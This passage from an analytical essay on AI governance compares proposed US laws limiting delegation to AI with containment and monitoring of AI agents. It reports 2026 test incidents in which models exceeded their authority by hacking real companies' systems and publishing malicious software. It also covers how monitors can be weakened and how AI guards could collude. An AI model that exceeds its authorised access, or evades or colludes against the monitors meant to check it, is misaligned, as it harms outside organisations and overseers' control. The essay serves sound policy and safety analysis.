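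| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Checks could expose delegation, but the bill sets no limit on it |

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would intervene late, when a company applies to release a model. Companies generally use their most capable models internally first, so a model could help build its successor before then. A slow approval process might lengthen the time a model spends on internal research. But in September, Schiff (2026) supported a legal requirement for independent monitors inside companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

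Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes this approach, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, while competing verifiers can adapt. But verifiers competing for AI companies' business may be tempted to judge them leniently. Audits under the bill would reveal most about delegation if they included the measures that Pistillo and colleagues propose.

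The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would require a test before internal use, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations demanded in a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). Violations would bring civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

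Most importantly for delegation, the regulator could order a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that such an order could in effect ban fully automated AI research. "Meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive, and a company could satisfy a careless regulator with a few people who approve everything. The regulator could define the word precisely by requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted flaws.

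A regulator with the power to limit how fast capabilities grow might protect human review more reliably, because companies would gain less by removing people. In the example with 100 steps, the company works 6.9 times faster than before with people still doing ten of them. If the law capped progress at five times the old speed, the company could keep all ten human steps and still reach the cap. It might still cut reviewers to save on wages, but it would no longer fall behind by keeping them. The regulator would need a measure of progress that companies could not easily manipulate, and designing one may be harder than writing the limit into law.

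The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. By then, according to the companies' forecasts, AI agents may be developing their successors without people.

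## How limits on delegation compare with containment

AI companies already use containment to restrict what their agents can do, while Congress debates what the companies may delegate to them. A company can run a model on computers cut off from the internet, give it passwords only for the files it needs, block actions that look dangerous and monitor what it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists reviews of code changes and protection for the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy.

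Containment, unlike a delegation limit, is meant to hold even if a system ignores its instructions. The two overlap when a computer enforces the delegation limit, as when a stockbroker's computer rejects an order above a customer's credit limit.

### Options and motives

In an essay written after his 2022 paper on power-seeking, Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which shapes what an AI system is able to do, from *motivation control*, which shapes what it is motivated to do. Societies use both to prevent crime, by making it difficult to commit and by teaching children that it is wrong. Containment and delegation limits are both mainly option control, while training a model to respect its instructions is motivation control.

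Carlsmith thinks researchers have focused too much on the extremes, in which people could either trust an AI system with any amount of power or stay safe whatever it wanted. A company could keep locked up a very capable system it had no use for. But to get any work out of the system, the company has to let it affect the world, and safety then depends partly on the system's motives.

His framework treats going rogue, or seeking power that people did not intend the system to have, as a gamble. Suppose that success is worth *V* to the system, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the steps involved. Failure costs it *L*, and simply doing its job is worth *S*. If the chance of success is *p*, going rogue is the better choice when

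*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*.

With illustrative values of 100 for *V*, 20 for *L* and 10 for *S*, the system does better to behave unless *p* is above 25%. Suppose containment holds *p* at 20%. If the owner then gives the system a large budget, which raises *p* to 30%, going rogue becomes worthwhile even though the containment has not changed. Training can help by making the system care less about power or more reluctant to deceive people to get it, either of which reduces *V*.

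If the system is so capable that *p* is close to 1, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and people's safety depends on whether it prefers *S* to *V*. Carlsmith considers it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would be in this position if AI advanced very fast, but he thinks people may well be able to avoid this situation.

The formula describes a system that plans ahead and weighs its chances. AI can also exceed its authority without such a plan, as several models did in 2026.

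### Access that nobody meant to grant

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. All three had used the same outside testing firm, Irregular. In such tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's tests had the same fault and that the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Meta also blamed a configuration error by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson said the Meta incident did not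 involve an escape from the test environment, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

These incidents involved both granted and seized power. People had knowingly told the models to break into something. In Anthropic's tests, they had also left off the safeguards that come with released models, to measure what the models could do, and let each run continue for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models seized access to outside organisations' systems, which nobody had authorised them to enter. The internet connection was neither granted nor seized, because nobody knowingly provided it and the models didn't have to break out to use it.

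Two other cases from the same summer are easier to classify, because it is clear whether the AI was given its access or took it without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

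In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When investigators replayed parts of that run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

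According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that its model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that this was not misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic's first account was similarly reassuring. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped by itself, but it carried on with the attack in most of the replays.

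Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A clearer delegation limit might also have helped, because the instructions never specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. When investigators added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

### METR's reasons for thinking the risk was low

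In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The evaluation group METR reviewed that claim in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

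The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report.

If the risk is low mainly because models cannot yet do much damage, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too. Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also thinks its current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment of this hidden kind.

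METR's second review, in November, covered AI that automates AI research and drew on much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic announced on October 15, in "An update on independent evaluators", that six METR staff would work inside the company. They have desks, company computers and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Amodei wants such evaluators to report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and assess how companies train their models as well as the finished models. In November OpenAI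 announced its own agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope.

The evaluators can see much more than they can publish. Under the older terms that applied to METR's October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. It cannot veto reports by the six embedded staff, but it can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on hidden evidence, but readers had to trust its judgement of that evidence.

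Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic for this role. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. Those terms answer part of the criticism by giving up the veto. Another part still applies, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away.

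Even so, people with this access could check both kinds of safeguard. They could look for gaps in isolation and monitoring, and find out whether the staff who approve an agent's work ever reject it.

### The two safeguards point by point

| | Delegation limit | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| **Who wants it gone?** | People who gain by delegating, such as managers and investors | An AI system that seeks power, and staff whose work it slows |
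| **Who pays for it?** | Mainly the organisation using the AI, in wages and delay | Mainly the developer, in security staff, computing and delay |
| **Is a breach visible?** | Often not, because careless approval looks like careful approval | Usually, if somebody checks the records |
| **Can one firm apply it alone?** | Yes, but rivals that delegate more may take its business | Yes, but only to AI systems it controls |
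| **Does it work against more capable AI?** | People find it harder to judge the AI's work and costlier to hold back | The AI is more likely to find a gap |

The 2026 incidents show that intrusions can go unnoticed unless somebody checks the records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

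Once investigators found the records, however, there was little doubt that a model had entered someone else's system. A breach of a delegation limit, by contrast, can be disputed even when every document is available. If an official approves 500 recommendations in a row, the file does not show whether she read them, and all 500 may have been correct.

A firm can contain its own models without waiting for its rivals, but it cannot contain theirs. It may also share suppliers with those rivals. One testing firm's faulty set-up affected several leading developers, so their safeguards failed together even though each company was responsible for its own models.

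### Whether developers want containment enough

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on delegation to be stopgaps because the people subject to them benefit from evading them. Containment may be easier to sustain, since developers have their own reasons to want it. A model that escapes containment could damage the developer's systems, expose its secrets or break the law in its name.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 partly supports this. In February it dropped its promise to pause, but it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found suspicious transcripts. It has since added monitoring and set requirements for outside firms that test its models without the usual safeguards. Containment can also be less of a nuisance than human approval, as with Claude Code's automated check.

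But containment also makes agents slower and less useful. An agent without internet access cannot look up documentation or download software. Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose that 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had at work in August, each take 1,000 actions a day, and that a monitor wrongly blocks one action in 1,000. If a person needs five minutes to clear each of the 30,000 daily false alarms, the company needs more than 300 people working on them full time. It could save half of those salaries by making the monitor less sensitive, and it would probably notice the saving well before it noticed an extra missed attack.

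Testing involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic says the field needs to weigh the realism that internet access adds to a test against the risk it creates. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company isolates its models and how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. People who can relax containment often have a legitimate reason to do so, as do officials who waive a delegation limit.

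Self-interest also will not make developers as careful as outsiders need them to be, because other people bear part of the harm. Developers wanted isolation even before the incidents, but apparently nobody checked that it was working. According to Sabin's source, the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures or safeguards for the tests. Developers will probably maintain basic containment, but they have less reason to adopt containment strict enough to hold a much more capable system, because each restriction on such a system prevents more useful work.

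### How each safeguard supports the other

A delegation limit reduces what a system can do if containment fails. If the furniture maker's purchasing system can read the accounts but cannot pay anyone, it has no money to use when it starts breaking into other parts of the firm. If it already controls the budget, it can pay outsiders for help, and the payments may look like ordinary business.

Containment makes a delegation limit enforceable. If an agent has the passwords needed to release a new model, a rule against releasing one is only an instruction. Without the passwords, the agent would have to get past a security barrier, which is more likely to be noticed than misuse of a permission it already has.

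Containment does not limit the authority that people have lawfully given to a system. Australia's Robodebt software raised unlawful debts without breaking into anything, so perfect isolation would not have prevented any of them. An isolated credit model can still reject the wrong applicants, and the furniture maker can become dependent on a system that never exceeds its permissions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore analyse sudden catastrophe and the gradual transfer of authority as separate chains of events. Breaking a link in one chain makes that outcome less likely but can leave the other chain intact.

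Containment can also involve handing power to AI. Carlsmith expects that restricting a superintelligent system would require a lot of work from other AI systems that are almost as capable. Those systems might collude with the one they are guarding, for example by approving behaviour they recognise as dangerous. A company that relies on AI guards, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do, therefore also needs to limit which decisions it hands to the guards. For example, it could let a monitor stop an agent without approval but require a person to approve restarting the agent or loosening a restriction.

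### The case for putting seizure first

One good reason to give priority to the risk of AI seizing power is that an AI system might take control before anyone could respond, whereas delegation usually happens in steps that people can see and sometimes reverse. Carlsmith thinks the default path leads to a *global vulnerability condition*, in which people keep their power only if they successfully restrict AI systems or if those systems choose not to take it. A failure at that point could be permanent and leave no chance to learn from it.

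Delegation limits would also be useless against a system that could take whatever people withheld. The furniture maker's yearly review achieves nothing if the purchasing system can alter the results or keep buying after the board has refused to renew its permission. There is now quite direct evidence that models sometimes exceed their authority. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its worst incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often to rely on their motives alone.

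These failures were not attempts to take over, and a permanent seizure of power is still as speculative as a permanent loss of control through delegation. But the case for putting containment and alignment first is convincing for the companies that build the most capable models. If METR is right that today's models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, these companies have to improve containment and alignment before their models become much more capable, and rules about who must approve a decision can't replace that work.

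Most other organisations, such as hospitals and benefits agencies, can restrict a model's access to their own systems, but they cannot retrain the model or inspect how the supplier guards it. They can still decide how much authority to give the model and whether to keep employing people who could do the work. Waiting until developers have solved containment would not make that decision any easier, because the staff may have left by then.

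The two safeguards compete most directly inside AI companies, where the same experts might investigate alarms or review agents' ordinary work. Alarms about a possible escape should usually come first. But if a company moves every reviewer to alarms, nobody will be left to notice when an agent does harm within its permissions.
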